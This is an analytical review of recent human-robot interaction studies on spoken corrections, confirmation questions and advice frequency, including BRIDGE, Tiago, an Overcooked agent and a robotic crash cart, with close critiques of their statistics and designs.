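People often can't describe what they want in advance, such as how hard a washcloth should press on their arm, but they can tell at once when something is wrong. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BRIDGE, a system that lets a person correct a robot by voice while it scratches, feeds or washes them. After a remark, the robot either says what it will change or asks what the person meant. The first kind of reply, which Wang and colleagues call an assurance, is an inform message, and the second is an ask message. Unlike MICoBot, the robot doesn't need to negotiate who does which step, because it does all the physical work.

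*CoRI* (2025), an earlier system from the same group at Carnegie Mellon University, only announces the robot's movements. It turns a planned movement into spoken sentences, most of which start shortly before the motion they describe. Sixteen people aged 18 to 49 found this robot's next action easier to predict than when a robot was silent or used a stock phrase ("I'm moving towards your elbow"). They could prepare for the movement but could not change it, whereas with BRIDGE the person speaks first and the robot responds to their request.

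### From a remark to a changed movement

The robot starts with a planned path for its gripper, made up of waypoints that each have a time, position, speed and force. BRIDGE's language model, GPT-4.1, receives a simpler version that lists only the body part nearest to each waypoint, such as "left wrist", or "none". Washing a forearm with four strokes takes 19 of these entries.

Suppose the person says, "Move faster near my wrist." The robot pauses once they finish speaking. GPT-4.1 receives the transcribed words, the simplified path and the previous exchange, and writes an edit that contains only what should change:

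`left wrist: velocity: 2.0`

It also writes one sentence for the robot to speak, in this case something like "I'm moving twice as fast around your left wrist." A motion planner then applies the edit and the robot continues. In the trials, the motion changed an average of 1.7 seconds after a remark ended, and the language model took 1.3 of those seconds.

The edit is short because a language model produces its output piece by piece, so a longer edit would mean a longer pause. The four strokes pass the wrist four times, so naming it once replaces four separate entries. GPT-4.1 can also change the speed or force of the whole path, or of particular waypoints if the person says something like "Go faster when you move away from me."

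By default, an increase doubles the value and a decrease halves it. Words such as "slightly" or "much" change the factor, up to about 3 or down to about a third. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang and colleagues give the example of "That was a bit too hard", which divides the force by 1.5. In another example, GPT-4.1 turns "Go slower near my arm" into half speed at both the left wrist and the left elbow. It can tell which arm the person means because the path goes near only one of them.

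A speed change near a landmark fades with distance. For an increase, the robot multiplies the speed at each waypoint by

1 + (k − 1) exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where k is the factor in the edit, d is the distance from the landmark and σ is 7 cm, a value that Wang and colleagues chose in pilot tests. If the robot was moving at 4 cm per second (an illustrative speed), the request would have this effect:

| Distance from the wrist | Multiplier | New speed (cm/s) |
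|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 2.00 | 8.0 |
| 7 cm | 1.61 | 6.4 |
| 14 cm | 1.14 | 4.5 |
| 21 cm | 1.01 | 4.0 |

The formula sets the speed only at waypoints, and the robot changes speed evenly between them. In Wang and colleagues' example washing path, each stroke has one waypoint near the wrist and one near the elbow, so the speed would fall steadily from one to the other rather than follow the curve in the table.

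Requests about position work differently. "Scratch higher up my arm" pulls the path's waypoints towards the elbow, and a request to stay away from the mouth pushes nearby waypoints away from it. The pull is proportional to a waypoint's distance from the elbow. With the published gain of 0.01, a default request would move a waypoint only 2% of the way there. Participants moved the scratching tool much further than that, so the working system presumably used a different scale.

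BRIDGE stores the last exchange, so a person can follow "Go faster" with "A little bit more" or "Undo that". To undo a change, GPT-4.1 outputs the opposite factor. Halving the speed of the whole path exactly reverses doubling it, but repelling a waypoint does not exactly undo attracting it, because the two follow different formulas and repulsion only works within 10 cm. The robot may therefore say it is undoing a change of position but end up somewhere slightly different.

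### When the robot asks instead

A remark like "This doesn't feel very good" could be about the pressure, the speed or the place. In that case, GPT-4.1 marks the edit as needing clarification and leaves the path unchanged. The robot asks, "Can you clarify what you'd like me to change?" A second, shorter prompt then combines the question with the person's answer to produce an edit. If the answer is still unclear, the robot asks again.

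Wang and colleagues keep the question open by instructing GPT-4.1 not to hint at speed, position or force unless the person has mentioned it, so that the person decides what to adjust. A more specific question, such as "Should I press more softly or move more slowly?", would be easier to answer, especially for someone who doesn't know what the robot can adjust, but it might steer them towards an option they hadn't been thinking of. The study did not compare the two kinds of question.

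Unlike CommPlan, BRIDGE also doesn't calculate whether a question is worth asking. GPT-4.1 decides from written rules and a few examples, and one of the rules looks risky. The rule is to ignore remarks that don't clearly ask for a change, and its examples are "I'm happy today", "I feel fast right now" and "I'm sore". But somebody might say "I'm sore" because the washcloth is hurting them. Under the rule, the robot would pause, say nothing and continue with the same pressure. It would be safer to ask, because an unnecessary question would take a few seconds, while a missed complaint could mean more pain. Similarly, GPT-4.1 is allowed to order a full stop only if the person explicitly says "stop".

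*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* takes reactions like these more seriously.

This 2026 paper describes an assistive robot that infers lasting preferences from comments such as "that scared me, it's too fast!" It uses clinical knowledge to interpret the comments and turns them into rules to follow later. In a study with ten people, this took significantly less physical and mental effort than a traditional way of collecting preferences. The approach could be combined with BRIDGE, since rules learned earlier might make some of BRIDGE's questions unnecessary.

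### The trials in a retirement community

Wang and colleagues tested BRIDGE with 18 residents of a retirement community, aged 74 to 90. Sixteen of them had no experience with autonomous robots. Each participant did three tasks with a Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm:

- **Scratching:** the robot began near the left wrist, and the participant had to direct it to stickers on the upper forearm.
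- **Feeding:** the robot offered three spoonfuls of applesauce, deliberately slowly at first, and the participant adjusted the speed.
- **Washing:** the robot wiped the forearm four times with a dry cloth, and the participant adjusted the pressure to their liking.

Participants did each task with three versions of the robot, in varying order. The first was the full system. The second made the same kinds of changes but never spoke. If a remark was unclear, it paused and then carried on as before. The third paused after every remark but ignored what was said.

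Both versions that obeyed commands worked. Participants got the scratching tool to the target and raised the feeding speed to three or four times its starting value. The ratings below compare the full system with the silent version that obeyed:

| Statement | Full system compared with the silent version |
|---|---|
| "The robot felt interactive and responsive" | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| "I was confident the robot understood what I meant" | Higher (p < 0.05) |
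| "I could tell exactly what changed in the robot's motion" | Higher (p < 0.05) |
| "I enjoyed the interaction" | No significant difference |
| "I felt in control of the robot's motions" | No significant difference |
| "I was able to achieve the overall task objective" | No significant difference |

All 18 participants said they preferred the full system, which is a clear result even allowing for some politeness towards the researchers.

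The ratings show a narrower benefit, with the largest effect on whether the robot felt interactive, which is close to measuring whether it talked. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two versions were equally effective because success and control did not differ significantly, but a study of 18 people could have missed a modest difference. The silent version already worked well enough on these tasks that the replies had little room to improve the outcome.

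The robot asked a question after 17% of remarks. Some of these remarks may have been vague and others misheard, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many were of each kind. They also did not test a version that only asked questions or only gave assurances, so we can't tell from the ratings which type of reply helped more.

### Feeling a change that never happened

With the robot that ignored commands, participants could easily see that the scratching had failed, and at least three-quarters rated their success at 2 out of 7 or lower. But when the same robot washed their arms, at least three-quarters rated their success at 5 or higher, which was not significantly different from the ratings for the full system. Some said they had felt the pressure change as they asked, although it had not, and a few reported changes of speed during feeding that had not happened either.

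Wang and colleagues explain this as an illusion of control, in which people credit their own action for whatever follows it. The robot's pause probably contributed to the illusion by showing that the robot had reacted to the remark. A cloth that stops and starts again may also feel different for a moment.

Part of the result has a simpler explanation. The goal was a pressure the person liked, so anyone who was comfortable from the start could truthfully report success. The study had no washing trial in which people gave no commands, so it cannot show how much the illusion added to the ratings. Participants' descriptions of changes that never happened are better evidence of the illusion than the ratings are.

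The evidence that BRIDGE can adjust force has a gap. Wang and colleagues plot the robot's position during scratching and its speed during feeding, but nothing comparable for washing. They cite the high success ratings instead, even though the robot that did nothing received similar ones. A record of the force the robot applied would show whether BRIDGE adjusted it.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) found similar effects with software in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*. They told people that an AI was adapting the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them, though nothing was adapting. People expected to do better and, in the second of two experiments, rated their performance higher afterwards. Their error rates did not change significantly. Kosch and colleagues recommend comparing a new system with one that only pretends to have the new function,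 as drug trials do with a sugar pill. The robot that paused and ignored commands was that comparison, and without it the washing ratings would have looked like a success.

Such effects vary a lot in size. *The Illusion of Control* (2018) reported that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, repeated the test with 762 people and estimated a gain of about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about 1 point originally. Only 28% of the people who had the non-working slider used it, and any benefit seemed limited to them. The effect could well be stronger in the washing task, because the researchers had asked everyone to adjust the pressure.

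Wang and colleagues argue that the illusion makes spoken feedback more important, because the person may not notice when the robot has failed to respond. But the feedback has to be accurate, and GPT-4.1 writes it before the robot moves, without ever receiving the robot's actual speed or force. If the robot is moving at 4 cm per second, a first "Go faster" doubles its speed to 8 cm per second. A second can only raise it to 10 cm per second, the safety limit, but the robot would probably still say that it was moving twice as fast.

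A person might notice a false statement about speed, but pressure is harder to judge. In the university's account of the project, Lindahl (2026) describes an exchange in which the robot, while scratching a resident, announced that it was increasing the pressure, and the resident replied that it was still too light. People can evidently disagree with the robot's assurances, but the study did not test how often they would notice a false one.

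The rating for "I could tell exactly what changed" has the same weakness as the success rating, since it measures how sure people felt. To test whether the replies informed them better, researchers could ask them after each remark whether the robot had changed its speed, its pressure or nothing, and compare their answers with the robot's records.

### Questions and assurances over time

All participants were positive about the questions. One said they would not otherwise know when the robot had failed to understand. Opinions of the assurances were mixed. Some people liked knowing what was about to happen, one said it didn't matter, and another said the robot "didn't need to repeat" what it was going to do. Another found them reassuring at first but thought they could become annoying.

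The difference makes sense, because BRIDGE asks a question only when something has gone wrong but gives an assurance after every successful request. The assurance also often tells people something they are about to see for themselves. Devin's table-clearing robot avoided this by mentioning only the work its partner could not see. By the same reasoning, BRIDGE could stay quiet about a change of position and confirm a change of pressure. It might still need to confirm remarks that its speech recognition was unsure of.

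Kaushik and Simmons (2026), in *Older Adults' Preferences for Feedback Cadence from an Exercise Coach Robot*, found that 100 people over 60 rated a robot coach's spoken feedback as less helpful when it was infrequent, so older people do not necessarily want a quieter robot. However, the participants were watching videos of somebody else exercising.

Each BRIDGE participant had only one session, so the study could not show whether the assurances become annoying over time. Wang and colleagues suggest adapting the amount of feedback to each person and reducing it as they get used to the robot. If the robot used people's ratings to decide what to leave out, it might drop the confirmations of pressure too, since people felt that their requests had worked even when the robot did not act on them.

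## How much a robot should say: experiments on confirmation and frequency

BRIDGE confirmed every change it made, and people disagreed about whether they wanted to hear these confirmations. Its trials could not show when a confirmation is worth the listener's time. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026) examined this more closely by varying whether the robot checked its understanding of a request before acting and whether that understanding was correct.

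Robots misunderstand requests partly because people make them indirectly. Someone who says "It's dark in here" in the evening probably wants the lamp on, but in the morning they may want the curtains open. An earlier study by Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, *Enhancing Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, compared a robot that understood such remarks with one that obeyed only direct commands. Of the 36 participants, those with the first robot rated the teamwork as more fluent (p = 0.017) and trusted the robot more (p = 0.025). But human operators were controlling the first robot, and participants worried about what would happen if a robot misread them.

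### Two robots and four ways to respond

The 2026 experiment had 32 participants in four groups of eight. Each group worked with a different version of Tiago, a mobile robot with an arm. The versions differed in whether the robot confirmed or not and whether it was right or wrong. Everyone did one low-stakes and one high-stakes task, in varying order, which makes this a 2×2×2 design.

In the low-stakes task, the participant and Tiago stocked the shelves of a pretend grocery shop. In the high-stakes task, they prepared an injection for an imaginary, critically ill patient. Tiago moved test tubes and boxes of powder, and the participant poured the powder. A timer counted down from ten minutes, although nobody had told participants to finish in that time.

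The researchers couldn't rely on every participant to speak indirectly, so they added a second robot that did. Diego, a talking head on the table, knew steps of the task that the participant didn't, and made three scripted requests in each task. In one of them, Diego hinted that Tiago should shake the test tube it was holding. Tiago's response depended on the group:

| | Tiago understands | Tiago misunderstands |
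|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | "Got it. I'll shake the test tube." | "Sounds like we did it wrong. Let's start over." |
| Confirms first | "Do you want me to shake the test tube?" | "Did we do it wrong? Should we start over?" |

Zhang and colleagues call the first row implicit and the second explicit, but Tiago spoke in both. The implicit version acted at once but could still announce what it was doing, so the experiment mostly compares informing with asking. The implicit version also repeated the participant's own names for things, while the explicit one described them precisely. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from the asking or from the wording.

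Outside the scripted exchanges, participants could talk to Tiago freely. GPT-4o wrote the robot's replies, and in two of the groups it was instructed to misread people in plausible ways, such as treating "Can you…?" as a question about the robot's abilities.

To measure grounding, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they and Tiago understood each other after each of Diego's requests. At the end of each task, they rated their own and Tiago's communication effort on similar scales. The grounding measure is a little odd because participants gave the rating just after watching two robots talk to each other, and in the scripted example Diego was the one who corrected Tiago's mistake.

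### What the ratings show

Zhang and colleagues analysed the ratings with a model for ordered scales. Each number below is a change in the log-odds of a higher rating, so +1.20 multiplies the odds by e^1.20, or about 3.3.

| Term in the model | Mutual understanding | Person's effort | Tiago's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms first | +2.68 (p = 0.096) | +1.20 (p < 0.001) | −0.11 (p = 0.940) |
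| Misunderstands | −10.74 (p < 0.001) | +3.91 (p = 0.016) | −2.32 (p = 0.117) |
| Medical task | −0.43 (p = 0.604) | +0.27 (p < 0.001) | +1.78 (p = 0.057) |
| Person's experience of physical teamwork | +0.30 (p = 0.425) | −0.11 (p < 0.001) | +0.12 (p = 0.768) |
| Confirms × medical | −1.33 (p = 0.149) | −0.25 (p < 0.001) | −1.74 (p = 0.097) |
| Misunderstands × medical | +0.97 (p = 0.337) | +0.38 (p = 0.640) | −1.70 (p = 0.104) |
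| Confirms × misunderstands | −2.00 (p = 0.242) | −3.63 (p = 0.061) | +4.73 (p = 0.021) |

The clearest result is that people felt understood when Tiago understood them. The coefficient of −10.74 is very large because the ratings for the two kinds of robot hardly overlapped. Confirming had no significant effect on this feeling, a result Zhang and colleagues sensibly treat as inconclusive.

The results for the person's effort need more care. In a model with interactions, the "confirms first" row normally describes only the baseline case, in which Tiago understands and the task is stocking shelves. To see the effect of confirming in the other cases, we have to add up the relevant rows:

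| Person's effort, relative to the lowest case | Stocking | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once, understands | 0 | 0.27 |
| Confirms first, understands | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| Confirms first, misunderstands | 1.48 | 1.87 |
| Acts at once, misunderstands | 3.91 | 4.56 |

On these estimates, confirming a request adds some effort when the robot has understood it and saves much more when it hasn't. Zhang and colleagues' statement that participants reported more effort when the robot was explicit therefore holds, on these figures, only when the robot understands. Very roughly, confirming would reduce effort overall if Tiago misunderstood more than about a third of requests in the shop, or a quarter in the medical task.

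But four of the seven estimates in the effort model, including the one for confirming, have a standard error of 0.002. That is far too small for 32 people who gave two ratings each, and the standard errors for confirming in the other two models are 1.6 and 1.4. Tiny, identical standard errors often mean that the software failed to calculate the uncertainty properly. If the standard error for confirming were about 1.5, its p-value would be roughly 0.42. So the reported effects of confirming and of stakes on effort are unreliable, as is the finding that confirming adds less effort when the stakes are high. The estimate for the cost of a misunderstanding (p = 0.016) has a more believable standard error, though it comes from the same model.

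Only one of the seven terms was significant for Tiago's effort. Participants thought Tiago was working harder when it asked and had the wrong idea. Zhang and colleagues reasonably call this suggestive, since about one of the 21 p-values in the table would fall below 0.05 by chance alone.

The groups were also small. With eight people in each of two groups, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.5 standard deviations, a very large effect. The researchers calculated that they needed 27 or 28 participants, but their main calculation was for a single effect in an ordinary regression. It takes many more people to show that the effect of confirming depends on whether the robot is right.

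### What participants said about it

The interviews fit the pattern in the second table. When Tiago understood and acted at once, people found the work easy and began talking to it more like a person. When it acted on a wrong idea, they had to notice the mistake, correct it and find another way to ask. One said they had to "think the way Tiago thinks". By the end they were "getting a bit resentful" and didn't want Tiago as a colleague.

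The researchers had removed the robot's confirmation question for that group, and another participant added a check of their own. Before asking for the powder in the medical task, they asked Tiago whether it knew where the 30 grams were. Tiago answered that it was the white box, so the participant knew it would pick up the right one.

People whose robot confirmed every request and was always right found the confirmations tiresome, especially in the shop. One "just wanted to press a skip button" and would have liked confirmations only when a misunderstanding was likely. Another gave very precise instructions to try to avoid them, but Tiago always asked anyway.

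In the medical task, the same questions seemed worthwhile. A participant whose robot asked and was wrong still called it "very analytical and very careful", and thought a hospital would need that. Hearing their vague request turned into a specific one also helped some participants clarify what they wanted.

Some of this evidence is hypothetical. The interviewers described the other versions to each participant, and at least two of the people who wanted more confirmation in the medical task had worked with a robot that never confirmed anything, so they had to imagine what its questions would be like. Thirty of the 32 participants noticed that one task was more serious than the other, but six said this made no difference to how they felt because it was only a simulation. The medical task also had a timer and required more precision, so the stakes may not be the only reason people wanted a more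 careful partner.

### Least effort or balanced effort?

Zhang and colleagues interpret their results using an idea from research on human conversation. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) had pairs of students arrange 12 cards showing abstract figures. One student knew the right order and had to describe it to the other, who sat behind a screen. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that partners in a conversation try to minimise their *joint* effort. A speaker can offer a rough description and let the listener help if that is easier than finding the perfect one.

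Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this the principle of least collaborative effort. The effort includes all the work both people do from when one starts to say something until both accept that the listener has understood it. The listener can show understanding without speaking, here by shaking the test tube. This would explain why participants felt fully understood by a robot that just did what they wanted, and why an extra question seemed like wasted work.

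The principle also suggests that a question is worth asking when a word is ambiguous. In one of Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's examples, someone says they are staying until Monday, and the listener checks whether they mean a week from tomorrow. The listener asks only about "Monday", which could mean two different days, whereas the confirming Tiago asked about everything.

Zhang and colleagues think the principle doesn't fully describe their participants, who accepted more work for both partners in the medical task even when Tiago had understood. They instead propose *balanced communication effort*, in which partners should share the effort and adjust it to how serious a mistake would be, even if that means more work than the minimum.

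This may not contradict the older principle, because grounding in Clark's sense only requires people to understand each other well enough "for current purposes". Injecting a patient requires a much better understanding than putting potatoes on a shelf, so people who check the dose twice may still be making the least joint effort needed to reach that understanding.

Kaupp's rule of asking only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost leads to similar advice. Suppose a confirmation takes 3 seconds and always catches a misunderstanding. If a mistake takes 30 seconds to fix, the robot should confirm when it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If a mistake is as bad as losing an hour, it should confirm when that chance is above about 0.1%. A robot that is right 98% of the time should therefore act without asking in the shop but confirm in the hospital. A planner like CommPlan could make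 this distinction without changing its interruption cost, because a worse mistake would lower the task reward more. The effort ratings leave out most of the benefit of confirming in the hospital, since they measure how hard people worked to communicate and not harm to the patient.

The idea of balanced effort adds the claim that people want to *share* the work. Some participants seem to have taken Tiago's questions as a sign of care, but none chose between a shared and an unshared way of reaching the same result. To test the claim, researchers could keep the number of mistakes and the total amount of talking the same, vary only which partner does most of the talking, and ask people which arrangement they prefer. They could also check the ratings by counting words and repeated requests and measuring the time people spend correcting mistakes.

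### How often should a robot give advice?

Tiago spoke when someone asked it for something. A robot can also offer advice that nobody has requested, and then it has to decide how often. Liu, Shrutika and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared four levels of communication using Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make soup together. The "robot" was a character on the screen, controlled by software that used GPT-4o:

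- **Inactive:** it worked without communicating.
- **Passive:** it replied and followed instructions, but never spoke first.
- **Active:** it suggested a strategy about every 20 seconds, and the person could also start a discussion.
- **Superactive:** it told the person what to do at every step.

Sixteen people played with all four on an easy, a medium and a hard kitchen layout, for 60 seconds each time. This gave 192 rounds. The harder layouts had more dead ends, and the hardest also had recipes with more than one ingredient.

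On the easy layout, teams did best with the passive agent, averaging 83.6 points. The average over all four agents was 53.6, so the other three must have averaged about 44. On the medium layout, the superactive agent did better than the passive one. On the hard layout, the active agent did best, followed by the superactive agent and then the two quieter ones. Participants complained that the robot wasn't as clever as they were on this layout and that they had to give it long instructions. Liu and colleagues think the frequent suggestions gave people more to work through without helping them enough.

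This pattern is plausible, but the paper reports no statistical tests of the scores. A correct soup was worth 53 points, and a flawed one was worth part of that. The average team scored about 31 points on the medium layout and 27 on the hard one, just over half the value of a correct soup. The order of the agents could have changed if a few more or fewer players had finished a soup before time ran out. One passage also gives the passive agent about 40 points on the easy layout, which conflicts with the 83.6 and probably describes the inactive agent.

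The rules of the game also favoured talking, because the clock stopped whenever the person and the robot discussed strategy. A long discussion might be annoying, but it could not use up cooking time the way it would in a real kitchen.

Players didn't always prefer the agent that scored best. On the easy layout, more than half chose the inactive agent, although it had the lowest scores. In another comparison, apparently on the medium layout, 56% chose the passive agent and nobody chose the superactive one, although its teams scored almost twice as much. Yet people generally rated the robot as more intelligent and more trustworthy the more it talked. They also disagreed more about the talkative versions, so the average ratings may combine people who liked the constant advice with others who strongly disliked it.

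Liu and colleagues explain the preferences by engagement. They argue that people enjoy a task most when its difficulty matches their skill, so people welcome advice when the task is too hard. They report a correlation of 0.93 between engagement and satisfaction (p = 0.003) and conclude that engagement causes satisfaction. With 192 rounds, a correlation that strong would have a far smaller p-value. The reported p-value fits a calculation with seven data points, probably one average for each level of the engagement scale. Averaging hides most of the variation between people, and even a strong correlation wouldn't show which causes the other.

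They use these results to derive a rule for how much the robot should say, based on whether the task is too hard for the person and whether it is too hard for the language model. The robot should give constant guidance only when the person needs help and the model can give it. If both the person and the model can do the task, the robot should make occasional suggestions. If the task is too hard for the model, the robot should speak only occasionally or wait for a request, whether or not the person needs help.

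The last part is the most useful, because a designer might assume that someone in difficulty needs to hear more. But the study didn't test the rule. Each agent kept to one level for a whole round, despite the word "adaptive" in the title, and the researchers didn't measure the players' ability or the model's separately from the scores. The results on the hard layout also depend on GPT-4o. A 2026 model would probably give better advice there, and if so, it should speak more often under the researchers' rule.

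### Speech and lights in a medical team

A robot that works with a team can interrupt several people. In *Help or Hindrance*, Tanjim, St. George and colleagues (2025) studied this with a robotic crash cart, a set of drawers on wheels that holds emergency supplies. The cart could help people find an item by naming its drawer or flashing the drawer's lights. It could also use speech or lights to remind the team to give the next dose of medication. A researcher standing behind the cart controlled it from a tablet.

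The main study had 84 participants in 26 sessions. Each team of three or four practised resuscitating a dummy three times, for five minutes each. One version of the cart used speech to help people find items and lights to give reminders, another did the reverse, and a third gave no help.

Participants reported the lowest workload when the cart used speech to help them find items and lights to give reminders. Workload was higher when the cart used lights for finding items and speech for reminders, and highest when it gave no help. These differences were significant for all six parts of the workload questionnaire, which covers mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well participants thought they had done. The researchers did not report how quickly teams found supplies or whether they gave the medication on time.

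People also rated the carts' usefulness and ease of use in the same order. We would expect people to rate a cart that helped as more useful than one that didn't, so the comparison between the two helpful versions is more informative. But those versions differed in two ways. One may have done better than the other because it spoke about drawers, because it didn't speak about medication, or both.

Tanjim and colleagues note that an item's location matters mainly to the person fetching it, while a reminder is for the whole team, and that people away from the cart can miss its lights. By that reasoning, the cart should light up its drawers and speak its reminders, but people liked this arrangement less. Perhaps they welcomed hearing "Drawer 1" because it met an immediate need, whereas spoken reminders repeated at fixed intervals whether or not anyone had forgotten. This is only a guess, and testing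 all four combinations of speech and lights would help settle it.

The analysis also treats the 84 people as independent, although teammates shared a session and probably affected one another's ratings. The p-values therefore understate the true uncertainty.

In an earlier pilot study with 19 people, the cart said "Kindly open drawer 1", and participants were often rummaging through the drawers before it had finished. The researchers shortened the prompt to "Drawer 1" and numbered the drawers. They also dropped warning sounds for these jobs because people couldn't tell what the sounds meant.

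In a companion study, *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments*, Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues (2025) tested the cart at a training event for healthcare workers. There, 115 people treated a robotic dummy of a one-year-old boy whose heart stops, while actors playing his family cried, shouted and interrupted. Each team had a cart that helped by speaking, one that helped with lights, or a standard cart.

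Participants with the speaking cart reported less effort than those with lights (p = 0.021) or the standard cart (p = 0.019). The evidence for other benefits is weaker than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, mental demand was also lower with speech than with either alternative, but the overall difference just missed significance (p = 0.054), and the researchers report a significant difference only between speech and lights. A test of all the workload scales together was not significant either (p = 0.086). Workload ratings were available for only 45 of the 115 participants because the breaks between exercises were short.

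The speaking cart could also ask "Which item are you searching for?" and then name the drawer. Some of its advantage may come from this exchange rather than from speech being easier to notice than lights. Frustration was slightly higher with the robotic carts than with the standard one, but the difference was not significant. One possible reason is that people asked for items that weren't in the cart, and it had no way to tell them so. One of the two people controlling it suggested adding a sentence for this.

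### Stakes, time pressure and skill

People welcomed an extra question from Tiago in the injection task but were too busy to wait for two extra words from the crash cart. All of these studies simulated urgent medical care, so the seriousness of the situation can't explain the difference. Someone who opens the wrong drawer can close it again, so waiting for a longer sentence could easily do more harm than the mistake, but someone who pours the wrong powder into a test tube can't take it out. A robot therefore has to consider the harm a delay would do as well as the harm an error would do. If the crash cart handed out drugs instead of pointing to drawers, it too might need to confirm them.

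In all three lines of work, the content of messages mattered at least as much as their number. Tiago's misunderstandings bothered people more than its questions did. Frequent advice in the cooking game seemed to lose its advantage when the advice was poor, and the crash cart may have frustrated people most when it gave no information about a missing item. Measuring frequency alone can therefore be misleading, because a robot whose messages are often wrong or useless will seem too talkative at almost any rate.

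Skill probably explains some of the other differences. The players needed little help on the easy kitchen layout and benefited more from it when the layout was harder. In the crash cart's laboratory study, 45 of the 84 participants had no clinical background and another 33 had six months or less. The effects were less consistent among the healthcare workers at the training event, who may have needed less guidance. But the training-event study also had far fewer ratings and compared different people with each other, so expertise may not be the reason.

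Extra talk can also serve a purpose unrelated to the task. In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a robot that made small talk lengthened the work significantly, but people reported much more rapport with it (p < 0.001) and answered 87% of its questions. A designer who wants people to enjoy working with the robot might keep the small talk despite the added time.

People may want fewer confirmations as they get to know a robot. *Exploring the Impact of Confirmation and Interaction During Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Zhang and colleagues, cites Smith and Dragone (2024) for a progression in which the robot first asks, later talks about what it is doing as it acts, and finally just acts. Smith and Dragone showed videos to over 100 people, so the progression reflects what viewers expected rather than how people behave after months with a robot.

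Zhang and colleagues suggest that a robot could judge when to confirm from the way people speak. Someone who switches from hints to direct orders may have decided that the robot doesn't understand, and might welcome a question. However, their participants also spoke more directly in the medical task to be careful, and one did so to stop the robot from asking questions, so asking that person more would have made things worse.
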